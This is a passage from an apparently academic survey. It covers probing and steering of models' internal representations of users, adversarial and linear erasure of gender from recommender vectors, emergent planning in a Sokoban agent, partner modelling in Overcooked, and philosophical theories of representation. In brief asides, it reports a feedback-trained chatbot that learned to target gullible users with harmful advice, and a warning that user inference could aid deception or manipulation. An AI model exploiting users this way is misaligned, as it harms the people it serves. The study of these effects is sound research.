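A network may also have a consistent but mistaken estimate of its user, so Holmov and colleagues trained probes to predict what a model would answer about the user, true or not. On real conversations, these probes reached a macro F1 of about 0.70 out of 1. Probes trained on users' explicit statements about themselves, such as "I am a teenager", scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more such statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations, so what they learned evidently transfers poorly to the way users ordinarily write.

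In their study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether inferences about users explained the chatbots' advice. They added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of each conversation. The average salary that a model recommended differed by at most \$883 between demographic groups but by up to \$20,000 between individual conversations. The conversation's topic best predicted these differences. Discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and discussing job hunting lowered it. Younger people discuss job hunting more often, so they receive slightly lower figures on average. An observer might conclude that the chatbot had inferred their age, when it may only have responded to the topic. Similarly, a recommender's vector may place a young fan of silent films among pensioners because of shared taste, without representing age.

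### How much of this comes from feedback

All these language models had learned about people from text before any feedback training. *Language Models Model Us* warns that the ability to infer facts about a text's author would help a future system deceive or manipulate its users. Chen and colleagues studied a finished chatbot, and neither they nor the later studies compare the same network before and after feedback training. Together, the results suggest that a network can acquire something like a trait representation without anyone designing it, but they don't suggest that feedback training produced it.

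Feedback could still change how a network uses information it already contains, as it probably did when Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target gameable users. Researchers could test this by probing and steering such a chatbot before and after feedback training. If the probes did equally well both times but steering toward "gullible" produced harmful advice only afterward, the training would have taught the chatbot to use an existing variable. If the probes beat the wording floor only afterward, the training would probably have created the variable or made it easier to read.

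A recommender trained from scratch on ratings or clicks avoids this problem, so Faverjon and colleagues' test, which moved users along a political axis and observed how the recommendations changed, bears more directly on what optimization puts into a system than any of the chatbot studies. Probing such a recommender also calls for a different baseline. As Garg points out, no representation can carry more information about a trait than the input does, and a classifier with access to all of a person's film ratings might identify gender better than Resheff and colleagues' probe did from 50 numbers per user. Their result would still hold, because they claimed only that the vectors retain information about gender. The right baseline for that claim is always guessing the more common gender.

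## Personal attributes that survive attempts to remove them

Engineers who find gender in a recommender's user vectors may want to remove it, usually for privacy or fairness. Their attempts also provide evidence about how the system stores the trait. If gender had its own number, deleting that number would remove gender and leave the record of tastes intact. Gender could instead be *entangled*, meaning spread across numbers or weights that the system also uses for other purposes, so that removing it would disrupt those uses.

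### Training against an adversary

A widely used method, *adversarial debiasing*, trains three parts together. An *encoder* turns a person's history into a short list of numbers. A predictor uses those numbers for the main task, such as recommending films. An *adversary* tries to guess the person's gender from the same numbers. (Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries steered people's choices, but this kind only guesses.)

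At each step, the predictor and the adversary adjust their weights to make fewer errors, while the encoder adjusts its own to help the predictor and hinder the adversary. The objective is

$$\min_{h,c}\;\max_{a}\;\;L_{\text{task}}\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}\big(a(h(x)),z\big)$$

where $x$ is the history, $y$ the right answer on the main task and $z$ the gender. The encoder is $h$, the predictor $c$ and the adversary $a$, and each $L$ measures errors. Because the adversary's error has a minus sign, the adversary maximizes the expression by guessing better, and the encoder minimizes it partly by making those guesses worse. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much hiding gender matters compared with the main task.

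Programmers usually implement this with *gradient reversal*. The gradient of an error shows how to change each number to reduce that error. When the adversary's gradient reaches the encoder, the program multiplies it by $-\lambda$. Some recommenders have no encoder, because training adjusts each user's vector directly. For such a recommender, Resheff and colleagues apply the reversed gradient to the vector $p_u$ itself, with step size $\alpha$:

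$$p_u\leftarrow p_u-\alpha\left[\frac{\partial L_{\text{rec}}}{\partial p_u}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial p_u}\right]$$

Suppose lowering one of the user's numbers by 0.05 would improve the recommendations, and lowering it by 0.08 would help the adversary. With $\lambda=1$, the update raises the number by 0.03.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

Gender can remain in the vectors even if the adversary ends up guessing at chance, because the encoder only has to make the current adversary fail. Suppose each person's vector is a single number, positive for women and negative for men. The adversary learns to guess "woman" for positive numbers. The reversed gradient then pushes the women's numbers down and the men's up until they have changed places, and the adversary is wrong about everyone. It learns the opposite rule, and the numbers move back. The adversary's accuracy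 averages about 50%, although at almost any moment everyone's gender can be read from the numbers.

A better check is to freeze the encoder after training and train a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with networks that read tweets. About 166,000 training tweets came with an estimate of the writer's race, and another 160,000 came from 436 users of known gender and age group. The networks predicted either a tweet's mood or whether it had mentioned another user, after the researchers deleted the emojis or names that revealed the answer. Every label was evenly split, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

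| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker after adversarial training | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50 percent in all four cases. The attackers used the same architecture and the same tweets, so they did better because the encoder no longer changed. On tweets not used in the training, the attacker in the first row reached 59.7 percent.

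Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, higher values of $\lambda$ and several adversaries at once, but no setting removed every attribute completely. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could not learn its main task.

### Gender and age in recommenders

Resheff and colleagues reported almost complete success in removing gender and age from a film recommender's user vectors. With vectors of ten numbers and $\lambda=0.1$, their probe identified gender for 71.3 percent of users and age group for 34.3 percent, no better than always guessing the largest group. The last film a user watched appeared among the top ten suggestions for 2.88 percent of users, compared with 3.05 percent before the removal. When they raised $\lambda$ to 1, other kinds of attacker, including decision trees, also did no better than guessing the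 largest group, but the share of users whose last film appeared in the top ten fell to 2.43 percent.

But this measure can miss a good deal of information because 71.7 percent of the users are men. If an attacker infers from the vectors that some users have a 10 percent chance of being women and others a 45 percent chance, the best guess is still "man" for everyone, and the attacker scores no better than the baseline.

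The method also backfired with vectors of 50 numbers. At $\lambda=1$, a probe identified gender for 86.0 percent of users and age group for 70.3 percent, far more than without an adversary. Resheff and colleagues suspect that a high learning rate made the training diverge. The example of the numbers that change places suggests how this could expose gender. Moving men and women far apart on the wrong sides makes the current adversary guess wrong, but it also makes gender easier for the next adversary to identify.

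Later studies used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each group, so that always guessing "man" scores 50 percent. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a user's history into a vector, with some random noise, and a decoder tries to rebuild the history from that vector. Items that score high in the rebuilt history become recommendations. In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) added a second adversary so that training would hide age as well as gender.

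*LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead altered the vectors of recommenders that were already trained. For each trait, it made a copy of the vectors and shifted the copy to reduce the estimated information it shared with that trait, while keeping it close to the original. It then blended the copies.

| Recommender | Trait | Attacker before | Attacker after | Chance | Change in ranking quality |
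|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, films | Gender | 70.7% | 57.2% | 50% | −4.5% |
| Autoencoder, music | Gender | 71.7% | 60.9% | 50% | −2.4% |
| Autoencoder with two adversaries, films | Gender | 69.8% | 57.1% | 50% | −2.4% |
| Autoencoder with two adversaries, music | Gender | 67.0% | 52.8% | 50% | −3.3% |
| Autoencoder altered after training, films | Gender | 72.1% | 53.2% | 50% | None |
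| Autoencoder altered after training, films | Average of gender, age and occupation | 49.4% | 39.6% | 29.4% | None |

The last column shows the relative change in a score that is higher when suitable items are near the top of the list. The figures for two adversaries come from the settings that hid gender best. Those settings also made film viewers' ages harder to estimate but had almost no effect on age estimates for music listeners.

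Two of the gender scores are close to chance, but each study used only one kind of attacker, and another kind might find more. Ganhör and colleagues also found that attackers did better than the adversaries, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Hiding several traits at once proved harder. In another recommender, Yu and colleagues lowered the attacker's score on gender from 71.3 to 51.2 percent by removing gender alone, but only to 55.1 percent when they also removed occupation. The copy without occupation still contained information about gender, and blending it with the copy without gender restored some of that information. Their method brought the attacker close to chance on all three traits in a dataset of 943 film viewers, but not in a larger one of 6,040. The attacker had fewer people to learn from in the smaller dataset, so the better result there may not mean that less information was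 left.

How much debiasing lowers recommendation quality is open to dispute. Ganhör and colleagues attribute most of the loss to how they chose the final version of each recommender. They picked the ordinary autoencoder when it performed best in training and the debiased one when its adversary performed worst, which was usually near the end. When they compared both near the end, they found no significant difference in quality. But a company would deploy the ordinary version at its best, and stopping the debiased one earlier would have left more gender information in the vectors. Yu and colleagues report an average quality loss of 3.4 percent across all their experiments.

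### Erasing a direction

Linear erasure replaces the contest between networks with geometry. *Iterative nullspace projection*, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. If $w$ is the classifier's list of weights, the method removes whatever part of each vector $x$ lies along $w$:

$$x'=x-\frac{w^{\top}x}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

Removing the direction a linear classifier uses to predict gender makes that classifier useless, but a new one can often still predict gender from another direction. The method therefore repeats the training and removal until linear classifiers fail.

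*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports tests in which a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. Much of the repetition therefore reflects a poor choice of directions, so the number of rounds may not reliably measure how widely gender is spread through the vectors.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if men and women have the same average vector, no linear classifier can predict gender with lower error than a constant guess, under any of the standard (convex) measures of error. This is because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so both groups get the same average score. The converse also holds, so linear erasure requires equal averages. *LEACE* gives a formula for a single projection that makes the averages equal while changing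 the vectors as little as possible. The guarantee applies to the data used to calculate the projection and may not hold for new users.

Equal averages don't make two groups identical. Suppose 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women like slasher films, and a vector contains one number, 1 for fans and 0 for everyone else. The average is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, so a linear classifier can do better than chance. Now subtract 0.2 from every man's number:

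| | Fans | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Women | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

A linear classifier trained in the usual way now learns nothing about gender from these numbers. But each of the four numbers still belongs to only one gender, so a nonlinear attacker, such as a decision tree that checks for 0.8 and −0.2, can identify everyone's gender. *Shielded Representations* (2023) therefore uses a neural network instead of a linear classifier to choose what to remove. That should stop more attackers, but it has no proof like *LEACE*'s.

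### What complete removal would cost

The slasher example also shows why removing gender information completely would make recommendations worse. Before the subtraction, the number measured only a taste for slasher films, but it could be used to predict gender because more men than women have that taste. To prevent that prediction entirely, an engineer would have to reduce the difference between the numbers for fans and for everyone else, which the recommender uses to suggest slasher films.

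He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for linear methods in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose male and female fans have the same average vector, $m_1$, and male and female non-fans have the same average vector, $m_0$. If a share $\pi$ of a group are fans, the group's average is $m_0+\pi(m_1-m_0)$. The share of fans differs between men and women, so their averages can be equal only if $m_1=m_0$, and then a linear recommender can't tell fans from non-fans. An eraser that gives men and women the same overall average must therefore either remove the linear information about who is a fan or leave a difference in averages between male and female fans, or between male and female non-fans.

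He and colleagues tested this with images. In one case, a hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which is common with that diagnosis. After *LEACE*, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues' method equalizes the averages separately for patients with and without the diagnosis, and recovered most of the accuracy lost with *LEACE*. The diagnosis still indicates how likely a patient is to have a tube.

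How much performance drops when a trait is removed depends on how strongly the trait predicts preferences. The theorem by Resheff and colleagues doesn't apply to traits that only weakly predict ratings, so it may be possible to remove those with little loss. This fits the small losses in the recommender studies.

But correlation can't explain all the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg split their labels so that race and mood were unrelated, and a perfect judgment of a tweet's mood would have revealed nothing about race. After adversarial training, the attacker still predicted race with 56.0 percent accuracy, which is better than chance, so the training had failed to remove information that the model didn't in principle need. Correlation made removal harder. When 80 percent of one group's tweets were positive and 80 percent of the other's were negative, the attacker reached 60.6 percent after adversarial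 training.

### Information about a trait and use of it

Elazar and Goldberg conclude from the leakage that text classifiers' decisions probably depend on demographic attributes. *LEACE* more cautiously treats information about a trait as necessary for using the trait, so removing all of that information would prevent a model from using it.

A network might retain information about race as traces of unusual words in the tweets, without treating the writer as a member of any group. The race labels came from a procedure that considered the writer's location and the words in the tweet, and the tweets that attackers repeatedly classified correctly included spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". Elazar and Goldberg suspect that the network's representations of rare words changed too little during training to lose their association with one group.

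A recommender could retain gender in a similar way. Suppose its vectors record twenty independent tastes, each shared by 60 percent of one gender and 40 percent of the other. An attacker who guesses gender from a single taste will be right 60 percent of the time, but one who counts how many of a person's tastes are more common among men will be right about 81 percent of the time. The recommender uses each taste to make predictions about the relevant films, but it never has to combine the tastes into an estimate of gender, as the attacker does.

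Gender would also be hard to remove from such a recommender, because removing it would mean altering the tastes themselves. The fact that gender can still be predicted after debiasing is therefore poor evidence for a gender variable. A trait that one deletion removed completely would be a better candidate. The slight loss of quality after debiasing is also inconclusive. It could mean that the recommender never relied much on gender, or that it learned other ways to make the same predictions during retraining.

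Attacker accuracy and ranking quality can't distinguish these cases, because neither shows which recommendations depend on the trait. A more direct test would compare men and women with the same recorded tastes. If their vectors still differed by gender, and changing that difference altered the recommendations, the system would be using something beyond those tastes. But in matrix factorization, the difference could only come from other ratings they had given.

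## Plans and partner models found inside model-free agents

It is hard to check what a recommender predicts about its users, because nobody knows exactly how they will react to a new item. With agents that learn to play games, researchers know the rules, can generate as many situations as they need, and can train the agent from scratch on reward alone. If they find a predictor inside a model-free agent, it must have formed during training.

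### An agent that learned Sokoban from reward

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on this game with one point for each box on a target, ten for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. They gave it no model of how boxes move and no search procedure.

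Their agent, called DRC (for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is a recurrent network whose activations follow the layout of the board. In the standard version, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates all of them three times before each move. Each update is called a *tick*. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99 percent of the levels in a separate test set. An agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84 percent, but an ordinary image-processing network solved 96 percent, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

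Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they tested for things a planner should do well. Their agent trained on levels with four boxes, yet its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. Making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level improved its performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent, although it received no new information. A table of stored moves would gain nothing from waiting, but the improvement does not show what the network computes during those steps.

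### Reading and redirecting a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained linear probes on the 32 activations that a layer stores for each square, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The labels came from what the agent went on to do.

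Averaged over the five possible answers, the best probe for box pushes reached an F1 score of about 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for a probe given only the contents of the square. When both probes were also given the eight neighboring squares, the scores were 0.95 and 0.52. This result avoids the problem Garg found in conversations whose wording gives away the user's age. The board contains everything needed to work out a route, but a linear probe cannot work one out, so the network must have done so.

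When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with some mistakes. The routes grew tick by tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first produced a short route that would have blocked a corridor with a box, then replaced it over the next few ticks with a longer route that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, its decoded plans predicted its eventual actions steadily better.

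Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the obvious first move is a mistake. One box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor, so the level can no longer be solved. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of standing still to do as well when it was 14 squares long. The probes showed a planned route growing backward from the far end. Once the route reached the entrance, the planned first move changed, and the agent pushed the box out of the way instead. A table of averages was enough for the similar choice between cookery and true-crime videos, but here the probes show the agent working out the later consequence before it moves.

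To test whether the agent uses its plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for a step or push to the activations of the first square on the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

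| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Chen and colleagues' steering of chatbots lacked this comparison with random directions. It matters here because random changes also often sent the agent the long way, though their effect varied greatly between random directions. A further experiment makes it less likely that the interventions simply disrupt the agent, which might cause a detour but should rarely improve its play. The agent solved none of 200 other corridor levels without time to think, but adding the right arrows enabled it to solve levels it otherwise failed.

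The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples, some of which also show failures. When the researchers removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in some levels but kept to the old route in others.

These plans became readable early in training, while the agent was beginning to benefit from extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also reports that the benefit appeared early, within the first 70 million steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without a pause.

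### How the network builds its plans

A probe combines many activations, so its success doesn't show where the network stores a plan or how it produces one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) answered much of this by examining the weights. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and each channel works like a map of the board, with one number per square. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, which the researchers call *path channels*, strong values mark squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction, or in one of several. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

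When the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

Changing the channels also controlled the agent better than using probes. In a test on 10,000 moves, changes to the channels for boxes made the agent take a different move of the researchers' choosing 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for a probe. The figures for the agent's own steps were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also rely on channels that only correlate with the plan. (Bush and colleagues' success rates are not comparable with these, because they come from a different test, in levels built to offer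 two routes.)

The network extends its plans with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute each square's new value from the values around it. Suppose a box stands on square 2 of a row and its target is square 6. The agent must push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network first marks square 2, where the box is, and square 5, which is next to the target. In a simplified form, the kernels then update the value $a(x)$ of the "push right" channel at each square $x$:

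$$a_{n+1}(x)=a_n(x)+w\,a_n(x-1)+w\,a_n(x+1)$$

The term with $x-1$ extends the route forward from the box, and the term with $x+1$ extends it backward from the target. If squares 2 and 5 start at 1 and the rest at 0, one update gives squares 3 and 4 the value $w$, and the two halves of the route meet. The update would also extend the route to squares 1 and 6, but the network adds negative values that stop it at its ends.

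The forward weight encodes the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Kernels for the other directions encode the corresponding facts. Together they form part of a dynamics model, although the agent's designers did not build one.

Other kernels extend a route around corners, but their weights are smaller, so a route continues straight until something blocks it. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it, so another can form. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near a wall positive in one level, and the network then planned a route through the wall.

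The researchers also used the account to improve the agent. Its plans fade as they get longer, and it could solve a zigzag puzzle only on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares. After they multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, it solved the puzzle on boards of up to 25 by 25.

The agent usually takes short routes, but only because they are complete sooner. In another experiment, the researchers gave it two unfinished routes, one of 7 squares and one of 13, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. An observer taking the intentional stance might assume that the agent represents route length and prefers shorter routes. That assumption would predict its moves well in ordinary levels, but it does not match anything in the network.

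Twenty-one of the network's channels have no clear meaning. The account also doesn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and move another, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes alters the plan without any apparent benefit. The researchers found the same main structures in four more networks with different random starting weights, but all had the same architecture and played Sokoban.

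That architecture probably made the planning easier to learn. The network applies the same kernels to every square, so it can learn once what a push does and use that knowledge everywhere on the board. In Guez and colleagues' tests, a recurrent network without the board-like layout solved only 74 percent of levels. Recommenders have no comparable built-in layout that matches how their users think, and people are much less predictable than boxes. The Sokoban studies therefore show that reward alone can produce a dynamics model in a model-free agent, but they don't show that it would produce a model of people.

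### Partners with different skills

An agent that works with a partner faces a problem closer to a recommender's, because it has to infer what its partner is like. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studies this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks have two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. The trained agent has a recurrent memory of 128 numbers. It earns reward for the soup the pair delivers and, early in training, also for steps toward making soup. Neither the reward nor the architecture refers to the partner's abilities.

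The partners are neural networks with fixed policies. They differ in how many time steps they must wait between actions on each subtask, so one may be quick with ingredients but slow to serve. The agent cannot see these waiting times, but it has an extra action that tells the partner which subtask to work on. It can deliver more soup by assigning each partner the subtask that suits that partner.

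The waiting times were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps in testing. Only 2 and 3 are in both lists, so 21 of the 25 possible pairs of test times include at least one that was absent from training. Across five kitchen layouts, agents that had trained with varied partners delivered more soup than agents that had trained with a single partner or had no memory. They were also better at giving each partner the subtask that the partner was faster at.

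Mon-Williams and colleagues then recorded the agents' memories during games with 46 different partners, 20 games for each partner in each kitchen. They count 24 test partners as new to the agents, so the 46 may include familiar ones. They trained linear probes on these memories to predict a partner's speed at each subtask. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the game went on. Accuracy rose most for agents that had trained with varied partners.

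Probe accuracy also rose for agents that had trained with only one partner, even though nothing in their training had rewarded telling partners apart. Any memory that keeps track of events in the kitchen probably picks up some information about a partner's speed. The better evidence for a learned partner model is therefore the additional accuracy that came from training with varied partners. The researchers tested the probes on new games with the same 46 partners, so the scores do not show that a probe could predict the speed of a new partner.

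A separate experiment replaced the partner halfway through a game. The first partner was fast with ingredients and slow to serve, and the second was the reverse. Soup production dropped at the change, then recovered as the agent shifted its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. In a two-dimensional map of the agent's memory states, the states before the change lay near those from games played entirely with the first kind of partner, and afterward they moved toward those from games with the second kind. The memory thus reflected the current partner, at least in this respect. About half of the agent's training games had included such a change.

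The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which could perceive only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding, so they never saw their partner. The partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. When paired with six new partners, blind agents that had trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those that had trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

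Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but they infer this from the number of soups made rather than from probing the agents' internal states. The six partners were also easy to tell apart, since three acted at random at most 10 percent of the time and the other three at least 90 percent. An agent could do well by tracking whether ingredients were reaching the pot and taking over if they were not. That would require memory, but not a graded estimate of the partner's skill. This strategy would resemble the betting app's counter of idle days more than the app's planner.

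### When a partner model is worth learning

The most important result is that exposure to different partners was not enough to make an agent track their abilities. When agents trained with varied partners but could not choose their partner's subtask, the probes recovered much less about the partner's speed from the agents' memories, even less than from the memories of agents that had trained with only one partner.

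A simple calculation helps explain why. Let $z$ be the partner's skills, $a$ the agent's way of playing and $R(a,z)$ the expected number of soups. The value of knowing the partner's skills is

$$V=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a R(a,z)\right]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_z\left[R(a,z)\right]$$

The first term is the average result when the agent can adapt to each partner, and the second is the best it can do with one way of playing for everyone. Suppose half the partners are better with ingredients and half are better at serving. A pair delivers 10 soups when the partner has the subtask they are better at and 4 when they don't. An agent that recognizes partners gets 10 soups every time, and one that doesn't averages 7, so $V$ is 3. If the game assigns the subtasks, with equal time on each, and the pair delivers 7 soups whatever the agent does, $V$ is zero. Reward then provides no training signal to strengthen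 whatever in the memory distinguishes partners.

A detail of the experiment supports this explanation. Mon-Williams and colleagues chose the trained agent's speed carefully. A faster agent tended to settle on a way of playing that did not depend on its partner, although it could still assign subtasks. The deciding factor seems to be whether knowledge of the partner improves the agent's decisions. Influence over the partner can make that knowledge useful, but the blind agents' success suggests that control over subtasks is not the only way, because their partners had only one subtask.

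The drop in probe accuracy may have other causes. An agent that assigns subtasks can store its assignments in memory. If it usually gives partners the ingredients they handle quickly, a probe could recover a partner's skills from the stored assignments. Agents that can't assign subtasks would have no such record. They also had less chance to learn about both skills early in a game, because their partners apparently changed subtask only halfway through. Showing both kinds of agent the same recorded games and comparing what the probes recover could separate these explanations.

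Recommenders influence their users, and knowing a user's trait can be very valuable to a recommender when different users respond best to different items. But a trait that rarely changes which item is best may not be worth learning from scratch. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 2 percent gameable users, the value of knowing the trait, $V$, was only 0.06 rating points. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target such users anyway, but it could probably already recognize the relevant cues.

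### From kitchen partners to people

If the Overcooked agent uses what the probes found, it has a trait representation of its partner. It does not need a dynamics model of its partner, because its instructions change what the partner works on but not how fast the partner works. The Sokoban agent has much of a dynamics model, but it models boxes rather than people. A system that learned how its recommendations change people's tastes would have to combine the two, tracking each person's hidden tastes and predicting how its own actions will change them.

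Human partners would make even the simpler task harder. A person who is slow with ingredients may be tired, confused or annoyed at taking orders, and may speed up with practice. The artificial partners had two fixed speeds and obeyed every instruction. Mon-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they studied simple representations in a single game. In the experiments where agents assigned subtasks, the researchers kept the best of five training runs for each kind of agent and kitchen, so the results do not show how reliably the partner model forms.

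Other researchers build the partner model explicitly. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a method called TALENTS, which learns a set of strategies from records of partners' behavior. During a game, it compares the current partner's actions with what each strategy predicts and updates its estimate of the partner's strategy. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that most partner models are specific to one task and presents one that carries over to other tasks with the same person. An implicit model might not carry over. For example, the Overcooked agent's memory could contain just enough to assign two subtasks, in a form useless for anything else.

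Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest testing portability by copying an agent's memory from the end of one game to the start of another with the same partner. If the agent adapted faster than it did with an empty memory, the copied memory would contain useful information about the partner. An intervention like those in Sokoban would test whether the agent relies on the speeds that the probes decode. Researchers could shift the memory along the probe's direction from "slow to serve" to "fast to serve" while keeping the partner the same. If the agent then moved that partner to serving, and shifts in random directions did not have this effect, its decisions would depend on the estimate of the partner's speed. The main experiments show only that the speed can be decoded and that the assignments tend to match it.

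## What theories of mental representation require of a user embedding

Suppose a video site learns a vector for each user from clicks alone, and Nora's vector has a high value in one direction. Users with high values in that direction like videos in which one person talks to the camera, and a questionnaire would show that they are lonelier than average. A probe could therefore predict loneliness from the vectors better than chance, and lowering Nora's value would change what the site shows her. It still isn't clear whether the value represents that she will click on these videos, that she enjoys them, that she is lonely, or nothing at all.

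Philosophers have long faced the same problem with brains. A representation's *content* is what it is about, and most philosophers think that anything with content can be wrong. A map that shows a lake where there is none *misrepresents* the land. This test is hard for Nora's vector to pass, because training penalizes it only for bad predictions of her clicks, and a vector can lead to bad predictions without misrepresenting her.

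### Information and learning

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, begins with information. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

$$P(s\text{ is }F\mid r,k)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F\mid k)<1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if its reading makes that certain. Dretske insists on certainty partly because of what happens with a lower threshold. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that both are true. He ignores remote possibilities, such as a broken spring in the gauge, by treating them as fixed background conditions.

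By this definition, Nora's value does not carry the information that she is lonely, because some people with high values are not lonely. The theorem by Resheff and colleagues uses a weaker, statistical sense of information, in which any correlation counts. Her vector does carry information about the clicks that produced it, since a sufficiently different click record would have produced a different vector.

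Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, so he explains error through learning. A child who learns to recognize birds from examples and corrections develops an internal structure that responds to birds. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", that structure misrepresents the airplane, because learning gave it the role of carrying information about birds.

Nora's vector also has a learned role, but the corrections it received were based on clicks, never on whether anyone was lonely. Dretske asks why a child who has learned to recognize water has not instead learned to recognize oxygen atoms, which all water contains. He answers that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The equivalent test for the site would use lonely people who never watch chatty videos and contented people who watch them all day. In both cases, a vector learned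 from clicks alone would reflect what the person watched rather than whether they were lonely.

Timing is also a problem. The airplane counts as an error, rather than as one more example, only after the child's lessons end. Many recommenders, however, never stop training. If the site updates Nora's vector after every click, it is hard to say when the vector could first be wrong.

A causal theory that gives a representation no role runs into what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. In the crude theory that *Covariance II* describes, a symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. If film students who study monologues also get high values, a high value would mean "lonely or a film student" and would be correct about both groups. The theory thus makes every apparent mistake part of the content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which applies this literature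 to machine learning, concludes that a causal theory has to consider what function a representation serves in the larger system.

### Functions that come from history

Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, traces a thing's function to its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped it, which is partly why hearts exist today. A thing can also derive its function from the device that produced it, and this fits a user vector well. Engineers keep a training procedure because its vectors lead to clicks, and Nora's vector inherits its function from that procedure. Millikan adds that a device in abnormal conditions may produce items that can't do their job. Such items are defective even if the device worked as it always does.

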